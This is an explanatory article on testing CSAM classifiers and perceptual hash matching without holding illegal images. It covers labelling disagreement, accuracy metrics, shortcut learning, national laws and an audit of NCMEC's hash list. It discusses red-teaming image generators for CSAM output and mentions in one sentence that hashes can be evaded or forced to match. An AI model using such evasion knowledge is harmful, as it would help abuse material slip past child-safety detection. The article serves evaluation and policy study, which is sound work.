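# Testing child-safety image classifiers when the target images are illegal to hold

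## What does a child-safety image classifier decide, and what would a proper test need?

A child-safety image classifier is a program that scores how likely a picture is to be child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images and videos that sexually abuse or exploit a child. Online platforms and police forces use these programs because they receive far more images than people can look at. The usual way to measure how often a classifier makes mistakes is to run it on a large set of pictures whose correct labels are already known. Here that set would have to include CSAM, which almost nobody who builds, buys or audits the software may lawfully hold. The evidence is therefore indirect, and judging it requires some idea of what the classifier should decide and what a direct test would look like.

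### Matching and classifying

The term "CSAM detection" covers two kinds of software. The older kind compares a short fingerprint (a hash) of each upload with a list of hashes of images that an authorised body has already reviewed. It finds this known material but can't find new images, which aren't on the list. Classifiers can flag new images because they score the content of a picture, having been trained on labelled examples. Google runs both on its services. The difference matters for testing because a match relies on a person's earlier review of the image, whereas a classifier's score on a new image is a guess that nobody has checked yet.

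What happens after a flag depends on who uses the software. Google staff review all newly identified CSAM before the company acts on it. Google then removes the material and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, which forwards them to police around the world. The account holder may get a warning or lose some services or the whole account, and can appeal twice.

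British police start by matching images against the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which stores the CSAM that forces across the country have acquired. One force quoted in the Home Office's *Child Abuse Image Database (CAID)* (2024) says that reviewing a case of 10,000 images used to take up to three days and now takes an hour. The Home Office's *Pioneering new tools to be rolled out in fight against child abusers* announced further software to sort indecent images into categories automatically. In the United States, according to Brooks (2026) in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, a Wyoming task force uses a Google tool and some open-source models for triage, or choosing what investigators open first. Flagged files move up the queue, so a file the classifier misses can end up at the bottom.

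Hotlines take reports of illegal images from the public, and they want to spare their staff some of the viewing. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) describes an automatic system that the Polish hotline Dyżurnet is working on with researchers for that reason.

AI developers also scan the pictures they collect for training. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in its data and removed them before training. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that all of Amazon's reports came from hash matches with known material. The count is therefore not evidence of how well classifiers work, or of how much new material was in the same data.

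### One label, two judgements

A picture counts as CSAM only if it shows a child (under 18, in British law and most others) and its content is sexual or abusive. Some developers divide their systems the same way. Gutfeter and colleagues plan one model to estimate age and another to detect sexually explicit content, with an alarm only if both give a positive result. Nudity does not determine whether the content is sexual or abusive. A family photograph of a naked toddler on a beach is ordinarily legal, and an image of a clothed child can still be sexual or abusive.

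*The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) measured how well people agree on the combined label. Five coders marked images from one closed British police case as illegal or not. One was a researcher who had spent more than eight years in a national police unit. The other four worked for the police force but did not do this job day to day. Each pair of coders had between 1,212 and 2,233 images in common and agreed on 87% to 95% of them.

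Most of that agreement came cheap. The great majority of the images were legal in both coders' eyes, and two people who answer "no" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of the two coders says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The ten pairs ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. (The paper counts four pairs above its cut-off of 0.61, but its table shows three, with a fourth at 0.60.) For the first pair, agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.55, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. When at least one coder in a pair called an image illegal, both did so in only 30% to 60% of cases. Among the images that all five coders had coded, all five said yes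 to 39 and disagreed on 73.

The coders in this work gave a single yes or no, so the kappas do not separate disagreement about indecency from disagreement about age group. Other researchers sometimes cite the work as if it had measured both. For example, Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues (2022) write in *Seeing without Looking* that it found high disagreement about each. The evidence on the sources of disagreement comes from focus groups held afterwards with the four police employees. They found age easy to judge for young children and hard for teenagers, especially where face and body suggested different ages or where make-up and clothes changed how old someone looked. When judging indecency, they struggled with beach pictures, studio portraits and any photograph where they could not tell who had taken it or why. One of them thought she might have sorted the borderline images differently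 on a different day.

Medical training does not seem to make people better at judging whether someone in a picture is an adult. Kloess and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cattaneo and others in which forensic pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists did no better than lay people at telling whether women in pornographic pictures were adults. When paediatric endocrinologists were shown pictures of adult women from sites that promote a youthful look, they judged the women to be under 18 about two-thirds of the time. A classifier trained on such judgements would learn the same mistake, and a test labelled the same way would count it as correct.

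In a follow-up, *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) gave 100 files to five police analysts who do grade such images every day. The analysts agreed almost perfectly on which of the three British severity categories an image belonged to (kappa 0.91), but they agreed less on age. The intraclass correlation for age was 0.63, where 1 would mean identical estimates, and the highest and lowest guesses for the same child were typically four to five years apart.

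But the head of the unit had picked the files, and each analyst placed all 99 analysed files in one of the illegal categories. With no legal images in the set, the 0.91 describes agreement about how serious an illegal image is, which is probably an easier question than whether an image is illegal. The analysts' median age estimates ranged from 3 to 8 years, and no one guessed higher than 16, so the study also provides little evidence about the boundary at 18, where the same analysts said in interviews that they had the most trouble.

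An analyst may answer "no" because of doubt about whether the person is a child. One analyst explained that he had to be satisfied a jury would also be confident that the person was a child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, works to a similar standard. According to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, IWF staff assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from CAID in 2025 and graded a significant proportion as non-criminal, in many cases because the content fell short of the legal threshold or because nobody could be completely sure that it showed a child. In October 2025 the IWF began sorting some of this non-criminal material into a new "exploitative" category. In just over two months it put more than 72,000 images there, some of which it had previously graded as simply lawful.

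So some negatives in an official collection are harmless, and others probably do show a child but nobody can prove it. A classifier that flags one of the second kind will be marked wrong when it may well be right. Laranjeira and colleagues note that police also decide partly on context, such as what else was on the same device. No program that sees only the one picture could reproduce those labels.

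### Counting right and wrong answers

A test set is a collection of images with known labels on which the tester runs the finished classifier. Since the classifier gives a score, the operator has to choose a threshold, the score above which an image counts as flagged. Suppose a test set has 100 target images and 900 others, and at some threshold the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

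| | Target images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |

Recall is the share of target images that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of other images that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Some papers instead give specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate, here 95%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are targets, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

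Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 93.5%. A program that never flags anything would get 90% on the same set, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that the classifier works. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, avoids this problem. It is 87.5% for the classifier and 50% for the program that never flags anything.

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually the false-positive rate. No single threshold suits every use. A police unit searching one suspect's laptop may accept many false alarms to avoid missing a victim, while a platform scanning the photographs of millions of families cannot. A vendor's recall figure is therefore of little use without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision also depends on how common target images are in the set.

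Brooks reports that hash matching and machine learning together accounted for 99.57% of the content Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, and presents this as a sign of how well the technology works. The figure is the share of reported material that software found first. It is not recall, because it excludes material that neither the software nor any user caught. It also combines the results of hash matching and classifiers, so it does not show how well classifiers perform on their own.

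### What the test set would have to contain

A proper test would first need real positives that cover different ages (including teenagers, who are difficult to classify), both sexes, different levels of severity, and both good and bad picture quality. A single recall figure from a test set of mostly young girls could hide poor performance on older boys. This is a real concern because in the Polish hotline's data, about 45% of the outlined people are female minors and 3% are male minors.

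The negatives matter just as much, and testers can easily choose ones that are too simple. If all of them are landscapes and office scenes, a program that only detects bare skin will look like an excellent CSAM classifier. Hard negatives are legal images that share something with the target, such as adult pornography (including images of young-looking adults), ordinary photographs of children, bath and beach pictures from family albums, and medical images. Reviewers meet such cases in practice, and according to Google's *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, the company consults medical professionals, among others, when it updates the reviewers' guidelines. The Polish set already contained hard negatives because people had reported most of its images as suspicious. Of its 2,770 fully annotated neutral images, 1,206 contained nudity or soft erotica.

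Several trained people should label each image independently, and the testers should record where the labels differ so that they can report results separately for clear and disputed cases.

The test images also have to be unrelated to the training data. Abuse images often come in series, and if a series is split between training and test sets, the classifier can do well by recognising a room or a face. Gutfeter and colleagues removed near-duplicates for this reason and found that many showed the same people in different clothes or were frames from one video. Ideally, some of the test images would come from a different source, since the images a classifier processes in use will differ from those its developers had. Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction*, assume there will always be a significant gap, or distribution shift, between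 CSAM and public data.

Hard negatives and unrelated sources both guard against shortcuts. A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the label in the available data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. For example, if a program is trained to recognise cows from photographs in which every cow stands in a field, grass predicts the label almost as well as the cow does, so the program may learn to detect grass. If it does, it will pass any test made of more photographs from the same farms but fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

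Something like this happened in the Polish project. The first model, trained only on the hotline's images, wrongly flagged some everyday photographs from COCO, a public collection. They showed people eating or holding something near their mouths, hands in close-up, and scenes with a bed. Gutfeter and colleagues blamed a shortage of neutral pictures in training, and report that these false alarms went away once they added more. Before the fix, the model had classified 98.4% of the COCO photographs correctly, so the problem hardly showed in the score. The researchers could see the pattern because COCO is legal and they could open the pictures. If the model had also been relying on beds to flag illegal images, those answers would have counted as correct, and nobody on the research team could have opened the images to check.

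Only the police and a few authorised bodies can legally hold the positives. Other testers can still obtain most of the hard negatives, though medical and family pictures raise questions of consent, and the hardest ones (sexualised pictures of real children that fall just short of a crime) are mainly in the same police and hotline files as the CSAM. Without access to the positives, outside testers also cannot check the other requirements. They cannot re-examine a doubtful label, see whether a test image came from the same series as a training image, or look at the images the classifier missed to find out what they have in common. Gutfeter and colleagues had better access than most, because they could run their models on the hotline's isolated server and read the aggregate results. But they were not allowed to look at the images, so they had to assume that some of the labels were wrong.

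## Who may lawfully hold test images?

Most countries criminalise possession of CSAM but exempt a few holders: the police, the bodies that receive reports and, within limits, the companies that make those reports. To test a classifier, however, someone has to obtain the images, copy them to a computer, label them and keep them long enough to repeat the test on the next version. A defence that covers one of these steps may not cover the others.

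### The United States

The main federal offences are in chapter 110 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2022). Section 2252 covers material involving the sexual exploitation of minors, and section 2252A covers what the statute still calls child pornography. The two overlap heavily, and both make it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess the images.

Each section has a defence to a possession charge for a person who had fewer than three items and who, promptly and in good faith, either destroyed them or reported them to the police. The person must not have kept them or let anyone except the police see them. This defence could protect an engineer who stumbles on an illegal picture in a training set, but not a tester, who needs hundreds of images and has to keep them. Neither section has an exemption for research. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who used to advise technology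 companies, says in CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem* that production and possession are serious crimes even when the purpose is research or testing.

Online platforms are in a different position because users send them the images unsolicited. The reporting law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258A*, requires a provider that gains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* notes that providers have no duty to search for it, so this law does not require American platforms to run classifiers.

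After reporting, the provider must preserve what it sent. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024, text on GovInfo), known as the REPORT Act, extended the preservation period from 90 days to one year. A provider may voluntarily keep the contents of a report for longer to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation. It must store the files securely, in line with a federal cybersecurity framework.

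A large platform can thus lawfully hold a sizeable collection of reported images for a year or more. Whether it may test a classifier on them is less clear, since none of these provisions mentions testing. Under the text on Lexaris, a provider loses the usual protection from lawsuits and prosecution if it acts for a purpose unrelated to its functions under the reporting sections. A platform could argue that the longer retention is meant to improve detection. That seems a reasonable reading, but the company's lawyers would have to argue for it, and a cautious legal department might not want to.

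Even if the reading is right, the collection has two weaknesses as a test set. Providers must permanently destroy an image if a law enforcement agency asks them to, so the set can shrink between versions of the classifier. More seriously, it contains only images the platform has already found. If an earlier version of the classifier found many of them, the new version will probably find them too, and its recall will look better than it is.

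Outsiders can't get the images from NCMEC either. Section 2258C allows NCMEC to give providers technical elements of CyberTipline reports for the "sole and exclusive purpose" of stopping online exploitation (Justia, *18 U.S.C. § 2258C*, 2021). These elements include hash values and internet locations but not the images (Counsel Stack, *18 U.S.C. § 2258C*). They are enough to test a matching system, but not a classifier, which needs images to score. PolicyRisk notes that the police can't supply the images, because the law bars them from giving images back to providers.

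In these sections, the provision that comes closest to letting an outside party hold test images is a protection for vendors, also in the Lexaris text. With some exceptions, nobody can sue or prosecute a vendor that NCMEC has hired and designated to support certain of its duties. This does not protect an auditor whom NCMEC has not hired.

### Britain

British law distinguishes between photographs, pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. A pseudo-photograph is any image, however made, that appears to be a photograph. A prohibited image is a drawing, cartoon or other non-photographic picture that meets a separate test in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. According to a law-firm guide on Mondaq, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to take, make or distribute an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 makes it an offence just to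 possess one.

Britain has something close to a research defence. A person charged with possessing an image can try to prove a "legitimate reason" for having it, and in *Atkins v DPP* (2000) the High Court accepted that genuine research could be one. The judges told lower courts to be sceptical of the claim and to ask whether the researcher really had no alternative. The defence does not cover "making" an image, which English courts take to include deliberate downloading or copying. A university with a legitimate reason to hold a collection could therefore still commit an offence by copying it onto the test server.

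The defences to a charge of making are mostly for officials. They cover work necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and the work of the intelligence agencies. Section 214 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) added one for Ofcom, the online safety regulator. In 2026, Parliament wrote a matching defence for a new offence and included people whom Ofcom engages or who assist it in its online safety functions. An outside specialist might therefore have a defence when working for Ofcom that they would not have when working for a vendor.

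In November 2025 the government announced what looked like a much wider permission. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child-safety charities would be able to become "authorised testers". Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, introduced the change in the Lords as a defence for authorised persons "to test and investigate technologies for child sexual abuse material". On its own, that phrase could cover software that detects CSAM.

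The law Parliament passed is narrower. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* defines "technology testing activities" as those done to investigate whether someone may have made or adapted a technology for creating prohibited material or facilitating its creation, or to test whether anyone could use the technology in that way. Both purposes concern tests of image generators and similar tools. A classifier doesn't create images or help anyone create them, so measuring its recall serves neither purpose.

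The definition may cover some use of classifiers, because it includes activities "in connection with" a qualifying test. An authorised tester who has to sort thousands of a generator's outputs might well use a classifier, and on a natural reading that sorting is part of testing the generator. Keeping the outputs afterwards as a benchmark for classifiers would be much harder to justify under the same wording.

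The narrow scope matches the problem ministers set out to solve. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that companies could not safely check whether their own models would produce CSAM, so they could not tell when their safeguards had failed. Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) extended the idea of such checks to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming, but did not mention detectors.

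The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as those who may test, and the memorandum adds staff of the Home Office or another department. The Home Secretary or another Secretary of State can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw the authorisation, and breaching a condition may become an offence punishable with a fine. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025), the plans also included a group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers who might find the work distressing.

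Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only let ministers create the defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. A company has no protection until those regulations are in force and it then receives an authorisation in its own name.

None of this gives developers access to CAID, the police database that would be the obvious source for a British test set. In its 2026 factsheet on child sexual abuse material, the UK government says the database holds millions of files. The use it explains at length is scanning travellers' devices at the border, where software looks for files already in CAID and alerts the officer without showing them. It gives no terms for using the images to train or test a developer's model.

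### The European Union and Brazil

Each EU member state has its own criminal law, within minimum rules set by a 2011 directive that targets possession "without right". According to the directive's recitals, this wording lets states provide a defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes, and lets authorities hold images to investigate crime. The EU therefore neither grants nor forbids a research exemption, and a university has to check its own country's law. Practical arrangements can be very cautious, as with the isolated server in the Polish project.

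The rules are changing, though mostly on points other than who may hold test images. According to a legal survey on Mondaq, the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 to bring AI-generated and deepfake material explicitly within the criminal law. Designing or adapting an AI system specifically to produce CSAM would also become an offence. The agreement still needs formal adoption, and national parliaments then have to write it into their own law.

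Brazil's child protection statute makes it a crime to possess these images. It exempts public officials, recognised reporting bodies and internet providers, but only while they are passing the material to the authorities. University research groups are not exempt, so Brazilian researchers such as Laranjeira and colleagues have worked through the Federal Police, which keeps the images.

### Are AI-generated images a lawful substitute?

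In Britain, testers can't avoid the law on photographs of real abuse by using realistic generated images instead. These count as pseudo-photographs, and the offences of making and possessing them are the same. Vicky Lankester, a lawyer quoted in the survey on Mondaq, sees no meaningful legal difference between a photograph of a real child, a generated image based on one and an image of a child who never existed. She thinks there should be a difference, at least between generated images and real photographs. Daniel Jackson, another lawyer in the survey, says it is uncertain which offence applies when an image is very realistic but still visibly artificial. Possession is illegal in either case, so this uncertainty affects which charge a tester might face more than the risk of being charged.

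American law is more complicated because the Constitution protects some images that British law forbids. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, reasoning that such bans are justified mainly by the need to prevent the abuse of children during production, and that no child had been involved in producing virtual images. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law, part of which (section 1466A) covers obscene depictions of minors even if the minors are not real.

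A federal appeals court ruled on that section on 25 August 2026. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, with producing, distributing and possessing images he allegedly made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and with sending some to a minor. The government conceded that the images in the charges showed no actual child. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), the court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. It relied on the 2002 decision and on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material at home. The other three charges still stand.

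The ruling gives a testing laboratory little legal protection. It concerns one defendant and images in his home, while a test set would be on a company's or university's servers. Somebody would also have had to produce or obtain the images. Pfefferkorn, quoted in El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*, stresses that prosecutors can still pursue people for producing such images, downloading them from others or taking them out of the house.

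A laboratory might argue that a carefully documented test set has scientific value, since material is legally obscene only if, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Section 2252A also has a defence for images made without any actual minor, but the defendant has to prove it, and it isn't available for an image altered to show an identifiable child. According to El Espectador, the two judges in the majority also noted that a generator may have learned from real abuse images. They could not tell from the case file whether that had happened, and they asked the Supreme Court to revisit the 2002 precedent. Few organisations would build a test set that relies on a defence they might lose while using it.

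In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) compares the US ruling with British law and finds that Britain has no real counterpart to the constitutional rules behind it. Even if an American laboratory could somehow justify a generated test set, sharing it with a British partner would therefore still be illegal.

### The dispute over a safe harbour

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to create a legal safe harbour, meaning a rule that protects people from prosecution if they test responsibly. Her concern in the CNA commentary is with red teaming, in which testers imitate a malicious user to find out whether a generator's safeguards hold. An AI company that does this thoroughly may commit a crime, and one that avoids it may release a model that produces CSAM for anyone who asks. She cites an Arkansas law that exempts good-faith testing of this kind, but thinks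 that the country needs one consistent policy. (She also cites the British measure as already enacted, though in early 2026 it was still part of a bill.)

Her main evidence comes from computer security. For years, researchers who looked for flaws in other people's software feared prosecution as hackers. Congress never passed a safe harbour for them, partly because careless or malicious people might have used it to escape responsibility. In 2022, after damaging Russian attacks, the Department of Justice adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith research. She concludes that the earlier threat of prosecution had deterred helpful researchers but not criminals.

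The analogy is good on deterrence but weaker on what happens when something goes wrong. A company can usually repair a software flaw after a researcher carelessly reveals it, but nobody can recall an abuse image once it has spread. Pfefferkorn accepts that leaks and people who falsely claim to be testers when caught are real concerns. She also reports that some politicians don't want to appear to be doing large technology companies a favour. The British scheme deals with sham testers by authorising people in advance, so that nobody can invent a testing purpose after an arrest, but this means small research groups have to persuade a minister before they can start.

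The IWF welcomed the British scheme, while Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC said, in Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, that it should go further and make testing compulsory. Both were talking about testing generators, and support for that doesn't imply support for lending out photographs of real victims.

The case for access is similar for classifiers. Developers and buyers need to know what the software misses, and survivors have a strong interest in this too, because an image that no system flags keeps circulating. But the possible harm is different in kind, because a red team produces new images, often of nobody in particular, whereas the most useful test set for a classifier would consist of records of crimes against actual children. In its response to the British announcement, the IWF said that AI tools allow criminals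 to victimise survivors all over again and turn their suffering into a commodity. It was describing offenders, whose purpose is the opposite of a tester's, but a survivor may still object to strangers keeping and studying the pictures, whatever the reason.

A test is more reliable when several people label each image independently and when someone opens the missed images to learn what they have in common. Both steps expose more people to the images, whereas American law requires providers to keep the number of employees with access to a minimum.

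Consent solves only part of the problem. The children could not have consented when the pictures were taken, and police have never identified many of them. Adult survivors could agree to the use of their own images, but a set limited to those images would be small, contain mostly older photographs and exclude every unidentified victim. Testing inside a police or hotline system avoids sending new copies to the developer, but it still uses the images without asking the people in them.

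## How is hash matching tested by people who cannot see the images?

NCMEC can't give platforms the images on its list, but platforms can still check most of a matching system because the system only has to establish whether two pictures are the same.

### From a reviewed image to a match

Hash matching starts with human review. NCMEC adds an image to its list only after a triple review, according to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024). Software then computes the image's hash, which NCMEC shares with platforms that want to scan for CSAM, so they never need the image itself. A platform computes a hash of each upload in the same way and measures its distance from every hash on the list. If the smallest distance is at or below a chosen threshold, the platform treats the upload as a match and can remove and report it.

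Hashes also come from the IWF and Google. The IWF verifies and grades its own images, and its *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* announced that the IWF would share the images' PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform. Google's *Transparency Report* says that when Google identifies new CSAM, it may hash the content and add it to an internal collection, and that it also contributes hashes to NCMEC.

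Matching systems use perceptual hashes, which change little when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. The hashes used to check whether two files are identical would work badly, because changing a single bit of a file changes the whole hash.

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, in 2009. They have published only an outline of it, from which Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps. The software turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it adds up how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers between 0 and 255. The hash is the resulting series of 144 numbers. The usual distance between two hashes $x$ and $y$ is the Euclidean one:

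$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{144} (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

Microsoft has not published an official threshold, so each user has to choose one.

PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, is open for anyone to inspect. The documentation of one version on pkg.go.dev lists the steps. The software shrinks the picture, turns it grey, smooths it to 64 by 64 pixels and applies a cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. It keeps the 256 coarsest patterns and records a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether its strength is above or below the median. The distance between two such hashes is the number of bits that differ, known as the Hamming distance. Researchers often divide it by the length of the hash, $n$, to compare algorithms:

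$$d_H(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i - y_i|$$

The recommended threshold for a PDQ match is a difference of 31 bits out of 256, or about 0.12. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would.

Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn an image into a 96-bit hash. In 2021 Apple planned to use it to look for known CSAM among photographs customers uploaded to iCloud. Apple abandoned the plan after critics objected, as Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* notes, but it had already published some of the most useful test results for any matching system.

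### Does the algorithm recognise a copy?

Testers can check hash matching with any lawful photograph, because the algorithm processes a holiday picture the same way as an abuse image. They copy the photograph, resize or recompress the copy, and measure the distance between the two images' hashes.

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, did this with 250,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They also compared unrelated photographs from the full collection of a million, making about 50 million comparisons for each algorithm. The average distances were:

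| Pair of images | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| Original and copy recompressed to 30% quality | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Original and copy enlarged 1.5 times | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Original and 96-pixel Windows thumbnail | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 0.500 | 0.497 |

On average, a copy's hash is much closer to the original's than an unrelated picture's hash is. Heavy recompression changed an average of only two or three of PDQ's 256 bits. Thumbnails are harder to match. Their average distance from the original is less than two standard deviations below the recommended threshold, so PDQ would probably miss a few in every hundred. For each of these changes, the worst-matched copy was nearly as far from its original as an unrelated picture. An average over 250,000 photographs hides such cases, which is a good reason for testers to publish the whole distribution.

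McKeown and Buchanan could not include PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls access to it. Steinebach tested it on 40,000 photographs from COCO, the public collection that the Polish researchers also used. His figures imply that about 98% of the recompressed or resized copies were within a distance of 150 from the original, and about 99% within 175. He considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise.

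Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report much worse results in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*. Among celebrity portraits they thought should match, PhotoDNA missed 24% at a threshold of 150 and 18% at 175. But they were measuring something different, because their "similar" portraits include pictures with a different colour filter and pairs in which the person has almost the same pose, which could be two photographs taken a moment apart. A system built to find copies has not failed when it treats these as different pictures. The choice of which pictures count as the same changed the miss rate more than tenfold, so a recall figure for matching means little unless the tester states that choice.

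These results don't show how well a system resists deliberate attack. Other researchers have found that people can alter images to avoid or force a match, and can partly reconstruct some pictures from their hashes.

### How often do unrelated images match?

A false match, or collision, occurs when two different pictures have hashes within the threshold. Testers can also use lawful images to measure how often this happens, and they learn most when they compare the hashes of those images with the real hash list.

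Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash without seeing the illegal images by comparing 100 million lawful photographs with hashes of NCMEC's collection. It found three false matches, which people confirmed by looking at the photographs. A separate test of about 500,000 adult pornographic images produced no false matches.

Zero errors in 500,000 may sound better than three in 100 million, but it is weaker evidence. Suppose each image has the same small chance $p$ of a false match, independently of the others. The chance of no false matches in $n$ images is then $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

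$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500,000 images, the upper bound on the false-match rate is 6 in a million. The rate on ordinary photographs was 0.03 in a million, so the pornography test cannot rule out a rate 200 times as high. If one pornographic image in a million matched by mistake, a test of this size would still find no errors about 61% of the time. Apple would have needed three million images with no errors to lower the bound to one in a million. Pornographic pictures also tend to come in sets from one session, so 500,000 of them may amount to far fewer independent trials.

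Apple allowed for some uncertainty by assuming a worst case of one false match per million photographs and planning to examine an account only after about 30 matches. At that rate, a library of five million photographs would produce five false matches on average, and the chance of reaching 30 would be far below Apple's target of one in a trillion. This calculation works only if false matches are independent. Somebody who takes 40 nearly identical pictures of one scene could get 40 false matches from one unlucky composition. Apple's reviewers would then have had to notice the mistake by looking at small versions of the pictures.

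The number of false matches also depends on the kind of picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed two sets of 202,599 unaltered pictures, one of photographs with no people in them and one of celebrity portraits. Counting only identical hashes, NeuralHash produced no collisions between different pictures in the set without people and 12 among the portraits. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced their results.

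They trace the difference to the bits of the hash. In photographs without people, each of NeuralHash's 96 bits was a 1 roughly half the time. In the portraits, 30 bits were a 1 either less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many pairs of bits tended to vary together. The hashes of portraits therefore differ less from one another. CSAM and family photographs both contain people, so a test made up mostly of landscapes would understate how often their hashes collide. A test on celebrity portraits would probably overstate it, since photographers frame them in much the same way.

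Two sets of PhotoDNA results seem to conflict. Steinebach compared 600 randomly chosen COCO photographs with the rest of a set of 160,000. The only pair with a distance below 200 was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. But Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who tested portraits, found one false match at a distance threshold of 150, and 32 false matches at 175.

Steinebach's test was too small to find errors as rare as those among the portraits, which largely explains the different results. He made about 96 million comparisons and found no false matches, which puts the rate below roughly one in 32 million. (This is approximate because comparisons that share a picture are not independent.) The portraits can be paired in about 20.5 billion ways, so 32 false matches are a rate of one in 640 million. Steinebach had warned that a service checking billions of images a day against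 a larger list might need a lower threshold.

Claims about PhotoDNA's accuracy are often unclear about what they count. In 2023 the European Commission gave a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this figure to a 2019 report in which Farid does not explain how he arrived at it. If the rate is per comparison between two images, a platform that checks uploads against 213,000 images (about the size of NCMEC's list in 2023) would get a false match roughly once in every 235,000 uploads. If it is per upload, the platform would get one in every 50 billion. Steinebach mentions a rate of less than one in a trillion and suspects that it combines test results with mathematical assumptions.

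A platform can avoid the ambiguity by comparing a large sample of lawful uploads with the hash list it uses, as Apple did. This gives a false-match rate per upload, and the platform needs only the hashes on the list, not the images behind them.

### Is the list itself correct?

If a custodian lists a harmless picture by mistake, every copy of it will match, however good the algorithm is. A platform's reviewers may notice individual mistakes when they open matched uploads, but checking the whole list requires access to the images behind it. Only the custodian or an auditor working on its premises can do that.

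NCMEC commissioned such an audit in 2023 from Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large businesses. Concentrix (2024) reports that nine moderators worked at NCMEC's secure office in Rochester, New York, from 16 October to 8 December 2023. For each of the 213,037 images and 325,885 videos on the list, two moderators independently judged whether it met the federal definition of child pornography.

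The moderators agreed with NCMEC on 99.99% of the 538,922 items and listed 59 exceptions. Fifty did not meet the definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in two cases the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

This is good evidence that the list contains few obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence about borderline cases. Reviewing each item twice meant nearly 1.08 million reviews, or about 120,000 per moderator in eight weeks. The moderators spent 40% to 65% of their working time reviewing. Assuming eight-hour days and no absences, that leaves roughly four to six seconds per review, and most of the items were videos. A few seconds are enough to notice a beach photograph that doesn't belong on the list, but probably not to judge whether someone is 17 or 19.

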